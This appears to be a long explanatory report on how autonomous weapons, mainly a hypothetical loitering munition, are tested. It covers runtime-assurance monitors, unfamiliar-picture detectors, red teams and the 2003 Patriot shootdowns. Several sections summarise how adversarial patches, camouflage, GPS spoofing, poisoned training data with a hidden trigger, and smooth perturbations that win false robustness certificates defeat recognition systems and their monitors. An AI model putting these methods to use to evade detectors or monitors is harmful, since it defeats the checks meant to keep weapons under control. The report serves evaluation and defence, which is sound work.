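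Stepwise approval is also harder for image recognition than for aircraft speed limits. Engineers can detect growing vibrations as an aircraft nears a dangerous speed, but there may be no similar warning that the munition is about to fail in slightly thicker haze. A few flights at each new limit are therefore not enough. Each 1% claim requires 299 clean trials, so the three conditions in the fourth stage alone would require 897.

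Repeated attempts weaken that evidence. If a munition with a true failure rate of 1% gets five attempts at the 299-trial test, and the changes engineers make between attempts don't affect that rate, its chance of passing at least once rises from 5% to about 22%. Approving each task separately can also overstate how reliably the munition completes the whole mission. If it succeeds at each of four necessary tasks 95% of the time, independently, it completes all four only 81% of the time.

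Approvals should also expire. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which covers command software and not weapons, argues that test evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only as far as the tested version, conditions and measures match reality. For systems that change in service, it treats evidence as inseparable from the question of when that evidence stops being valid. A new version of the munition's software or a new enemy decoy should therefore cancel at least some of the munition's approvals. The Department of Defense suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough, but notes that most models for this ignore changes in the environment.

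### A monitor that can take over

ISO 34503 covers how to write down operating limits, but its scope excludes monitoring them. One way to monitor them is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to cross a safety limit.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can verify thoroughly. In the munition, it would work like this:

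1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor measures the munition's position, height and speed.
3. It calculates every state the munition could reach before the next check, even if the complex controller behaved as badly as possible.
4. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the munition within its limits from each of those states.
5. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
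6. The complex controller gets control back only when the munition is well inside the limits, so that the two don't keep swapping.

If R is the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, x is the current state and Δt is the time between checks, the switching condition is:

switch if any state in Reach(x, Δt) lies outside R

The monitor therefore has to act before the munition reaches the limit. Suppose a munition flies at 40 metres per second straight towards the edge of its box, with a tailwind of 10 metres per second. If the simple controller turns at a 30-degree bank, the munition travels about another 400 metres towards the edge before it starts to move away. A one-second delay adds 50 metres, and a position uncertainty of 30 metres adds 30 more. The monitor should intervene 480 metres from the edge, which leaves about 82 of the 100 square kilometres for the complex controller.

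If jamming increases the uncertainty to a kilometre, the monitor has to take control 1,450 metres from the edge, which leaves the munition only about 50 square kilometres to operate in freely. If a false navigation signal makes the munition's estimated position wrong by several kilometres, the monitor may fail to stop it from leaving the box.

ASTM International's standard F3269 applies the same pattern to aircraft, with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around the complex software. The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that can contain any algorithm with a suitable interface. Developers can therefore replace the AI without redesigning the monitor, as long as the aircraft and its limits stay the same. The X-62A's safety system similarly protected test pilots from unproven agents. The guidebook lists drawbacks, including a more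 complex design, extra computing and the need to test the monitor itself. It also describes a significant challenge in finding a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time.

### Avoiding the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is probably the best evidence that this approach works. It compares an F-16's predicted recovery path with a stored terrain map and takes over when there is barely enough room left to recover. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter force, requires the system to act only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

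The recovery manoeuvre determines when the system must act. An upside-down aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second might need 1.5 seconds to roll upright, during which it would lose 150 metres. It would lose about another 135 metres pulling out of the dive at 5 g. The system would therefore have to act at just under 300 metres above the ground, plus a margin. If it acted five seconds earlier, it would take over about 500 metres higher and could interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose.

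The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots, perhaps because the company updated its count later. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one case in which a pilot lost consciousness during training and the system rolled the aircraft upright. The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to these collisions, and also describes an extension that avoids other aircraft.

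Auto GCAS has several advantages over the munition. Surveyors have mapped the ground, which doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response to an imminent collision with it. Investigators can also judge afterwards whether an intervention was necessary by calculating whether the aircraft would have crashed without it. If a monitor stops the munition from attacking a vehicle, investigators may never find out what the vehicle was, or whether stopping the attack was right.

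*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with a robot arm for grasping space debris, which had 20 written requirements. The arm's runtime monitors detected faults the researchers deliberately introduced. But tests on the physical robot revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation, so engineers need to test monitors on real hardware too.

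### What counts as a safe fallback

Runtime assurance is only as good as its fallback action. A driverless car can usually stop. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection drone for underground mines that retraces its path and lands after a failure such as a lost signal. Even in that case, possible hazards include collision, fire and explosion.

The munition can't stop in the air, and it carries a warhead. It could disarm itself and fly to a field its users chose before launch, but people may be in the field by then. It could keep circling until conditions improve, if it has enough battery. It could destroy itself in the air, but that would scatter fragments below. The best option may change during the flight, so the simple controller also needs evidence about the ground beneath the munition. If 5% of 1,000 launches end in a fallback, 50 munitions come down somewhere other than on a target,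 and the test team should include them in its estimate of harm.

Holding fire is probably the safest fallback for a munition that hunts vehicles, but if a gun that protects a ship from missiles holds fire, the crew could be killed. Any fallback also gives the enemy a reason to trigger it, for example by using smoke to make every munition turn back.

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

A monitor can't measure most of what makes a picture difficult to recognise, so developers often add a detector that scores how different each picture seems from the training data. If the score is too high, the munition holds fire. The score might be based on the recognition software's confidence or on the picture's distance from known examples in the software's internal representation.

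The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar pictures can have similar scores. Suppose that the scores of familiar pictures follow a bell curve, and the team sets the alarm at the level that 5% of them exceed. New conditions raise the average score without changing the spread. The detector then catches the following shares of the new pictures:

| Rise in the average score | Share of new pictures that trigger the alarm |
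|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 26% |
| Two standard deviations | 64% |
| Three standard deviations | 91% |

A lower threshold would catch more unfamiliar pictures but also cause more false alarms. If the munition examined 200 familiar vehicles and returned at the first alarm, a 5% false-alarm rate would end nearly every mission. To limit unnecessary returns to one mission in 20, the team would have to raise the threshold so far that the detector caught only about 7% of pictures with a two-standard-deviation rise. It would be better to use the detector only on vehicles the munition is about to attack, and skip any that trigger an alarm. The team could then keep the original threshold and lose about 5% of proper attacks.

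A change across a whole area is easier to detect than a change in a single picture. If the alarm used the average score of 20 independent pictures, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, it would detect a one-standard-deviation rise in the scores more than 99% of the time. However, successive frames of one vehicle are far from independent, and a normal average doesn't make any particular vehicle safe to attack.

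Peper and colleagues report that their method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. But it needs runs with a record of the system's true state, and a munition over enemy territory has no such record.

These detectors are poorly suited to catching decoys because they flag unfamiliar images, and a decoy is designed to look like a familiar tank. A very good decoy could get a lower unfamiliarity score than a real tank under an unusual camouflage net, so the munition would attack the decoy and spare the tank. An alarm also doesn't mean that the software is wrong, since it may still recognise a muddy tank even if its training data contained only clean ones.

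### No independent truth about the target

A monitor can check the munition's height with an altimeter, its flight time with a clock and its position with satellite or inertial navigation. It can also compare the aim point with a list of protected places, such as hospitals. These checks reduce the harm that bad recognition software can do. But a strike on a bus on an ordinary road inside the permitted area would pass all of them, because none tests whether the object is a lawful target.

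The Department of Defense writes that runtime assurance ensures ethical use by enforcing predefined safety constraints and preventing unintended harmful actions. That claim seems too strong for a weapon that selects its own targets. A runtime monitor can block attacks outside a permitted area, but it can't enforce a rule against attacking civilians without a way to recognise them.

A second recogniser could act as the monitor, but it would probably share some of the first one's mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. If it shared half of them, the munition would still wrongly flag about half as many civilian vehicles as before, and a good decoy could still fool both recognisers.

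Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, got better results with software that plans medical evacuations and other staff work. Their monitor checks where things go, the order of events and the contents of documents. In simulation, using all three checks stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while using only one or two let a substantial share succeed. The monitor can stop an aircraft with medical markings from carrying ammunition across the front line, but it doesn't assess whether anyone intended to deceive.

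It also relies on a cargo list that mentions the ammunition, and the munition has no such list for the vehicles below it. Friendly vehicles can carry transponders, but civilian vehicles usually don't, and the enemy could copy a civilian signal. A person who confirmed each target could use information the munition lacks, such as a report that a convoy is carrying refugees. But the munition would then no longer be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, and it would need a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

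## How is a system tested against an opponent who adapts?

A test score is an average over the conditions in which the testers flew, and an enemy can change those conditions. Suppose the munition succeeds 98% of the time in condition A, against a tank in the open, but only 40% of the time in condition B, against a tank under a certain kind of camouflage net. If 5% of the test flights involve nets, the munition scores about 95%:

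0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951

If the enemy then hangs up enough nets to make B 80% of encounters, the same munition succeeds only about 52% of the time:

0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.516

In general, let s(c) be the success rate in condition c, and p(c) the share of encounters that take place in that condition. The usual test score is:

average = Σ p(c) s(c)

Against an enemy who adapts, the team needs the lowest average that the enemy can bring about:

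worst case = min<sub>p in P</sub> Σ p(c) s(c)

P is the set of all mixes of conditions the enemy can bring about. The worst case is 52% if the enemy has nets for 80% of encounters, and 40% if it has nets for all of them. Someone has to set limits on P, because an enemy with unlimited means could keep every tank in a tunnel, and the worst case for almost any weapon would be zero.

The choice between these two measures can decide which weapon a ministry buys. Suppose a software update raises the success rate against netted tanks to 70% but lowers it to 93% against tanks in the open. On the original test mix, the new version scores 92%, about three points worse than the old one. When 80% of encounters involve nets, the new version scores 75% and the old one 52%.

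The original mix also measures the weakness imprecisely. Only 15 of 300 flights would involve nets, so the 40% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. If the team splits the flights evenly between the two conditions, the margin shrinks to about eight points. The team can then report the two rates separately, and commanders can work out the average for whatever mix they expect.

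### What the enemy can change

| What the enemy acts on | Examples | Intended result | Why testing is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and navigation | Jamming, false satellite signals (spoofing) | The munition loses its position or accepts a wrong one | The enemy saves some signals for wartime |
| Appearance | Camouflage, decoys, adversarial patterns | The munition misses a tank or attacks something else | The enemy can change designs within days |
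| Data and software supply | Corrupted training data, tampered updates | The munition fails only when the enemy wants it to | Ordinary test cases may never set off the fault |
| Tactics | Moving at night, driving among civilians | The munition finds few targets it may attack | The possibilities depend on human ingenuity |

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation for a DARPA programme, marks eight points at which an enemy could attack a military AI system, from the scenery an army photographs for training data to the finished weapon's video feed. Bastian, an Army officer who manages the programme, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

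Even a small false navigation signal can do harm. Hickey and Vlahopoulos included three satellite-positioning attacks in their simulated convoy tests: blocked signals, a constant error and an error that grows over time. A constant error of 1.1 metres plus a drift of 0.1 metres per second made the driverless vehicle fail. An aircraft over open fields can tolerate larger errors than a truck in a convoy, but at the same drift the munition would pass its 30-metre limit after five minutes and be 240 metres off by the end of a 40-minute flight.

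Most published trials on appearance concern adversarial patterns, which are images that a computer designs to lower a recogniser's score. To a person, they may look like meaningless coloured shapes. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests with three real cars, filmed from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. The printed patterns reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Patterns on the ground around the car had worked best when added to pictures digitally, but patterns on the roof generally did better in the physical trials, probably because they moved with the car and stayed in view. A test team that used only digital pictures would have ranked the two threats in the wrong order.

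Another recent trial found a much smaller effect. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put a printed pattern on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to roughly 20 to 50 metres. The detector never lost the vehicle in 21 trials. By the same arithmetic that applies to failure-free flights, this rules out only success rates above 13.3%, so it is consistent with the pattern's success rate of about 12% in simulation. The 21 trials came from seven poses, and if pictures from the same pose tend to succeed or fail together, the upper bound could be as high as about 35%.

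These two results may be compatible, because Woo and Lee measured a drop in confidence, whereas Shrestha and colleagues counted a success only if the detector lost the vehicle. The patterns and detectors also differed. Distance mattered too in the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, where the attack on one recognition model worked 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres but 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. The munition would cross the last 30 metres in under a second at its cruising speed, so a pattern that works only at that range would probably take effect too late to save the tank.

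Shrestha and colleagues also compared each pattern with a plain decal of the same size. Against ordinary detectors, the plain decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the pattern's apparent effect. Anything stuck on a roof makes a vehicle look less familiar to a detector, so a trial without this comparison can make a pattern seem far more effective than it is.

Camouflaging the whole vehicle seems to work better than adding a decal. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for computer-designed camouflage on a 1:18 scale model. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to scenery that did not match the real test site. Similar attacks work against detectors that identify drones by their radio signals. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), altered transmissions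 hid one type of drone from such a detector, which still recognised most other types. The drones were only three to seven metres from the antenna.

Ordinary nets and decoys probably threaten the munition more than any of these patterns, because the enemy can use them without knowing anything about the software. Corrupting the training data requires more access, but the corruption is harder to find. If the enemy has trained the recogniser to ignore any tank with a certain marking, the munition will behave normally until that marking appears. A thousand successful test flights against unmarked tanks would not expose this flaw, so the team also has to know where its training data came from and who could have changed them.

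### Attacks built for the defence under test

Training can make a detector harder to fool. In a physical trial in *ARMOR* (2026), a pattern on a car roof cut an undefended aerial detector's confidence to 0.01, while a hardened detector kept a confidence of 0.75. But the attacker in that trial had the training data and the original detector, not the hardened one. An enemy who captured a hardened munition could design a new pattern against its detector, and the trial didn't test how well the detector would resist that.

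Testers therefore begin with a threat model, a written statement of what the enemy wants, knows and can do. For the munition, they might assume that the enemy wants its tanks overlooked and can repaint or cover them, but can't alter the munition's software. They should probably also assume that the enemy has recovered an unexploded munition. Testers call it white-box access if the enemy can read the software, and black-box access if the enemy can only show the munition pictures and watch the response.

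*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, with knowledge of that defence and within the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes non-adaptive tests, such as running a library of existing attacks, as "of very limited utility", although they are much easier to run.

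A system can withstand existing attacks and still be vulnerable. Many of these attacks calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would lower the recogniser's score, adjust the pixels accordingly, and repeat. Some defences make this calculation unreliable without removing the underlying weakness. The attack then fails and the defence looks strong, but an attacker using a different method can still exploit the weakness.

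Shrestha and colleagues had a similar problem in 2026. Their first attack on one recognition model succeeded 0.5% of the time, hardly more often than a plain decal, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the model's design made it immune. After they fixed the attack's search method, it succeeded 5.9% of the time. A low success rate can mean that the attacker did a poor job, so testers should ask for evidence that the attack works on at least one system.

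The best-known evidence that defences fail in this way comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 of the defences they examined. These defences had recently appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and no single strategy would have beaten them all. Their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, but the attacks they used were incomplete.

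Later work hasn't removed the problem. One idea was to let the defence adapt as well, by adjusting the model or its input for each new image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested a range of these defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) and found that none significantly improved on fixed defences. Some weakened the underlying model, and all needed more computing power, which a small munition may not have to spare.

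Tramèr and colleagues also concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own careful analysis. AI agents can now write and run much of the attack code, so that conclusion may be out of date. If it is, such attacks will take less work for both the test team and the enemy.

Testers also have to decide how to combine the results of several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool the munition on 20% of pictures, but on different ones. Its accuracy is 80% against each attack separately, but falls to 60% if the enemy can pick the better attack for each picture. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends reporting the lower figure. That figure is somewhat pessimistic for paint, since a crew paints its tank once and can't change the pattern when the munition approaches from another side. It is more realistic for a jammer that can switch signals while the munition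 is in flight.

Much of this work falls to a red team, a group with permission to play the enemy. The red team should be independent of the developer, since people who attack a defence they designed easily overlook what they missed when designing it. In the case of the 13 broken defences, outsiders found what the designers had missed. Independence from the developer may still not be enough if the red team had the same military training as the people who wrote the munition's requirements.

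### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, called a robustness certificate, that no small change to a given picture can alter the recogniser's answer. If f(x) is the answer for picture x, δ is a change to the pixels and ε is the size limit, the certificate guarantees:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for size, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Within the limit, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do.

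One common method, randomised smoothing, works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise of strength σ to each.
2. Run the recogniser on all the copies and take the most common answer.
3. Work out p, the share of noisy copies that give this answer, with an allowance for sampling error.
4. Calculate the limit as ε = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p), where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

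If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 99% of the copies give the same answer, then ε is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values. A change of this size spread evenly over all of them alters each value by less than half of one brightness step out of 255. Changing all three colour values of a single pixel by half their range would take a larger change, of size 0.87, and a camouflage net changes thousands of pixels.

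Other certificates hold for any change within a patch of limited area. They suit a roof decal better, and Shrestha and colleagues list certified methods among the possible defences against such decals. Neither kind of certificate applies when an enemy alters the whole vehicle.

A certificate does not protect against decoys, because it guarantees only that the recogniser's answer will stay the same when a picture changes slightly. If the munition mistakes a wooden decoy for a tank, the certificate may guarantee that it will keep making this mistake. Certificates do not cover tactics either. If an enemy parks a real tank beside a school, the recogniser still identifies the tank correctly, but the munition also has to decide whether to attack.

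An attacker can exploit the certificate itself. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes an attack that makes changes larger than the certified limit but too smooth for a person to notice. The recogniser gives a wrong answer, and the defence issues a valid-looking certificate for it. An operator who took certificates to mean that an identification was reliable would be misled.

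### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. According to DARPA, defences at the time protected only against specific attacks their designers had defined in advance. GARD aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack. Pentagon budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) described existing defences as brittle and attributed this to weak testing as well as the focus on individual attacks.

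GARD's test tools are probably its most durable products. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a library of attacks and defences, photographs of physical adversarial patterns, and defences that researchers can practise breaking. DefenseScoop reports that DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down in 2024.

Armory lets researchers test different defences against the same known attacks and compare the results. This helps them reject bad defences, but it can't replace attacks designed for a particular defence. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a German research institute, proposes an open robustness benchmark for 2027–2029. The same applies to that benchmark, and developers would probably learn to pass any benchmark they can download.

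The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attack and is meant to build a red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the AI. For this reason, DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

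SABER plans two nine-month series of exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle navigating rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each series has experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine, so the red team can learn from one experiment before the next. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each event will last at least seven days. The organisers will vary how much the red team knows, from white-box to grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which presumably means no access.

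Bastian gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. If an attack cuts a drone's success rate from 90% to 45%, P is 0.5. With equal weights, a T of 0.5 and a C of 0.2, R is 2.5.

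The formula gives better scores to quick and cheap attacks, which seems right because an enemy can repeat them. But an attack that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect would score 3, better than one that halves the drone's success rate. Bastian's slides also show a feasible region for the three quantities, perhaps to exclude such cases. For the munition, it would be simpler to report each attack's damage, time and cost separately.

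According to DARPA's answers to prospective contractors, SABER's red team will share what it finds, but the programme does not include making the tested systems more robust. Much of the work is probably still to come. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in field tests.

### Stand-ins for enemy equipment

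Armies seldom own the enemy's newest jammers and decoys, so they build threat surrogates for the red team to attack with. These stand-ins are based on intelligence reports, photographs and captured parts. A surrogate can be wrong in the same ways as a simulator, and the team can't check it against the real equipment until someone captures it.

When a known physical relationship links an uncertain quantity to its effect, testers can calculate how much the uncertainty matters. In open air, the distance at which a jammer has a given effect grows roughly with the square root of its power. Suppose analysts estimate an enemy jammer's power at between 10 and 100 watts, and the surrogate used in the test emits 10 watts. If the surrogate disrupts the munition's navigation within 5 km, a 100-watt jammer could disrupt it within about 16 km. Placed in the middle of the 10 km by 10 km box, the 10-watt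 jammer would affect 79% of the area and the 100-watt jammer would affect all of it. The team should therefore test at several powers and report the result for each.

With decoys, there is usually no such formula, and averaging over the possibilities can hide the danger. Suppose that analysts think the enemy has one of three decoy designs:

| Design | Probability that the enemy has it | Munition's success rate against it |
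|---|---|---|
| Painted canvas | 60% | 90% |
| Canvas with a heater | 30% | 80% |
| Full copy with a heater and metal skin | 10% | 30% |

The weighted average is 81%, but the enemy doesn't pick a design at random for each encounter. If the enemy has the full copy, the munition will succeed 30% of the time until the war ends or somebody updates the software. A commander who would accept a consistent 81% success rate may not accept a one-in-ten chance of 30%.

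An adversary's behaviour is the hardest thing to copy in a test. According to the Department of Defense, one limit of adversarial testing is that its assumptions about how an adversary behaves may not match real threats. The department's guidebook recommends repeating such tests with varied kinds of attack as testers learn more about the system. A red team can also work without an intelligence report, by asking what would defeat the munition and then what an enemy would need to do it. This finds weaknesses the enemy hasn't discovered yet, though it can't show which ones the enemy will use.

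### When to stop

A ministry needs a rule for when to stop red-team testing, preferably one it has chosen before the testing starts. The red team can always ask for another month, and if it finds nothing, critics can say it didn't try hard enough. A ministry that waits for certainty would never field anything, and its existing weapons also have weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

The simplest rule fixes the red team's resources. The ministry might accept the munition if five specialists with full access, $200,000 and eight weeks can't reduce its success rate below 80%. This gives a definite result that other teams can try to reproduce. The result is reasonable evidence of how the munition would perform against a militia with fewer resources than the red team, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against a state that can assign hundreds of engineers for years.

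A second approach sets a minimum cost for the enemy to defeat the system. Suppose a countermeasure costs $1 million to develop and $500 per vehicle to install, or $1,000 per vehicle in total for 2,000 vehicles. If it lowers the munition's success rate from 95% to 50%, the average number of munitions needed to destroy a vehicle rises from 1.05 to 2. At $50,000 per munition, the munition's owners pay about $47,000 more for each vehicle destroyed. That is an excellent bargain for the enemy, so the red team has found a serious problem that the developers should fix. If the cheapest effective countermeasure cost $100,000 per vehicle, the enemy might spend the money on something else, and the red team would have a good reason to stop searching.

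The cost of a countermeasure can fall quickly, though, because most of the effort may go into inventing it, and an enemy can then get it free from an ally or a captured manual. The rule also suits military success better than civilian safety. An enemy who wants the munition to hit a bus, so that pictures of it turn the public against the munition's owners, may pay far more than the price of the munition.

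The ministry can also estimate how many weaknesses remain. If two red teams work separately, and one finds 12 weaknesses and the other 10, with 6 in common, a method that biologists use to count fish gives a total of:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different weaknesses between them, so an estimated four remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Red teams probably overlook the same weaknesses, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes, so more than four weaknesses probably remain. A large estimate is still a good reason to keep testing, but a small one doesn't justify stopping.

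Bastian includes the attacker's time and cost in SABER's formula, but uses them to measure the red team's progress, not to decide when a weapon has been tested enough. Whatever rule a ministry adopts for ending a test, the result applies only to the version of the munition tested and the countermeasures the red team could imagine at the time. If engineers change a defence after the test, *Obfuscated Gradients* requires a new attack that takes the change into account. The Department of Defense recommends that red teams keep trying to defeat autonomous systems after the systems enter service. A ministry that follows this advice has to pay for a red team for as long as it keeps the munition.

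## What happened when such systems were tested and used?

Armed forces rarely publish how a weapon performed in use after it passed its tests. The fullest public account concerns Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a missile. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

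### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, reports that the battery crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

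The programmers had based the software's rule for recognising such missiles on the many types available worldwide, which made it so broad that a Tornado coming in to land fitted it. The inquiry concluded that the rule should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A broad rule is understandable in peacetime, when nobody knows which missiles the next enemy will have, but somebody has to narrow it before the war starts.

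The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. A reply to the encrypted challenge, called Mode 4, would have prevented the attack. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other nearby aircraft.

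According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led a review of the shootings for the Army, puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

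The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot missiles destroyed near Karbala on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives one of two accounts of how this happened. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so they could check again before firing. Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

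The other account is US Central Command's, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. If this is correct, the crews treated agreement between the two batteries as strong evidence, although both used the same kind of radar and software.

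In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that was tracking him. According to a report cited by UPI (2003), the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode.

### What the tests had shown about Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot had only nine enemy missiles to engage, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

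Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, which would look excellent in most peacetime tests. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, testers would need about 61,000 friendly sorties without a mistake, about one and a half times as many as the coalition flew in the war. Yet the same two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, a share the Army considered unacceptable. That share depends on how many missiles the enemy fires as well as on the weapon. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2% of engagements.

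Exercises had already shown the Army that friendly fire was a problem. In one called Green Flag, in 1988, testers simulated jamming of IFF and radio. According to a thesis that UPI cites, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly fighters that strayed into their zones, compared with 6% when IFF was working. A 1993 test in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft and air defences also produced "unacceptably high levels" of simulated friendly fire, according to the National Research Council. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

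A 1995 simulation study suggested that if crews waited 60 seconds before firing, friendly fire would fall by 86% and no additional hostile aircraft would get through. Friendly aircraft that left their planned routes did so for between 30 and 79 seconds, and hostile ones for at least 90. The crew that fired on the Tornado would have found this rule hard to follow, because they believed a missile was coming at them and would hit in perhaps a minute.

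Hawley found that a series of operational tests had also revealed the software's tendency to misclassify objects. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crew training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but never tested whether they could. Their training may have made them less likely to do so. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

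The earlier testing therefore lacked a trial of software and crew together, in which friendly aircraft behaved unexpectedly and IFF sometimes failed. In 2006, the Army ran a test closer to this on new software intended to fix the problems. Hawley reports that simulated friendly fire and the conditions that cause it were still far too frequent. The human performance problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software. By 2017, the Army had added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but according to Hawley it had not substantially lengthened their training.

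### Automatic defences in narrow settings

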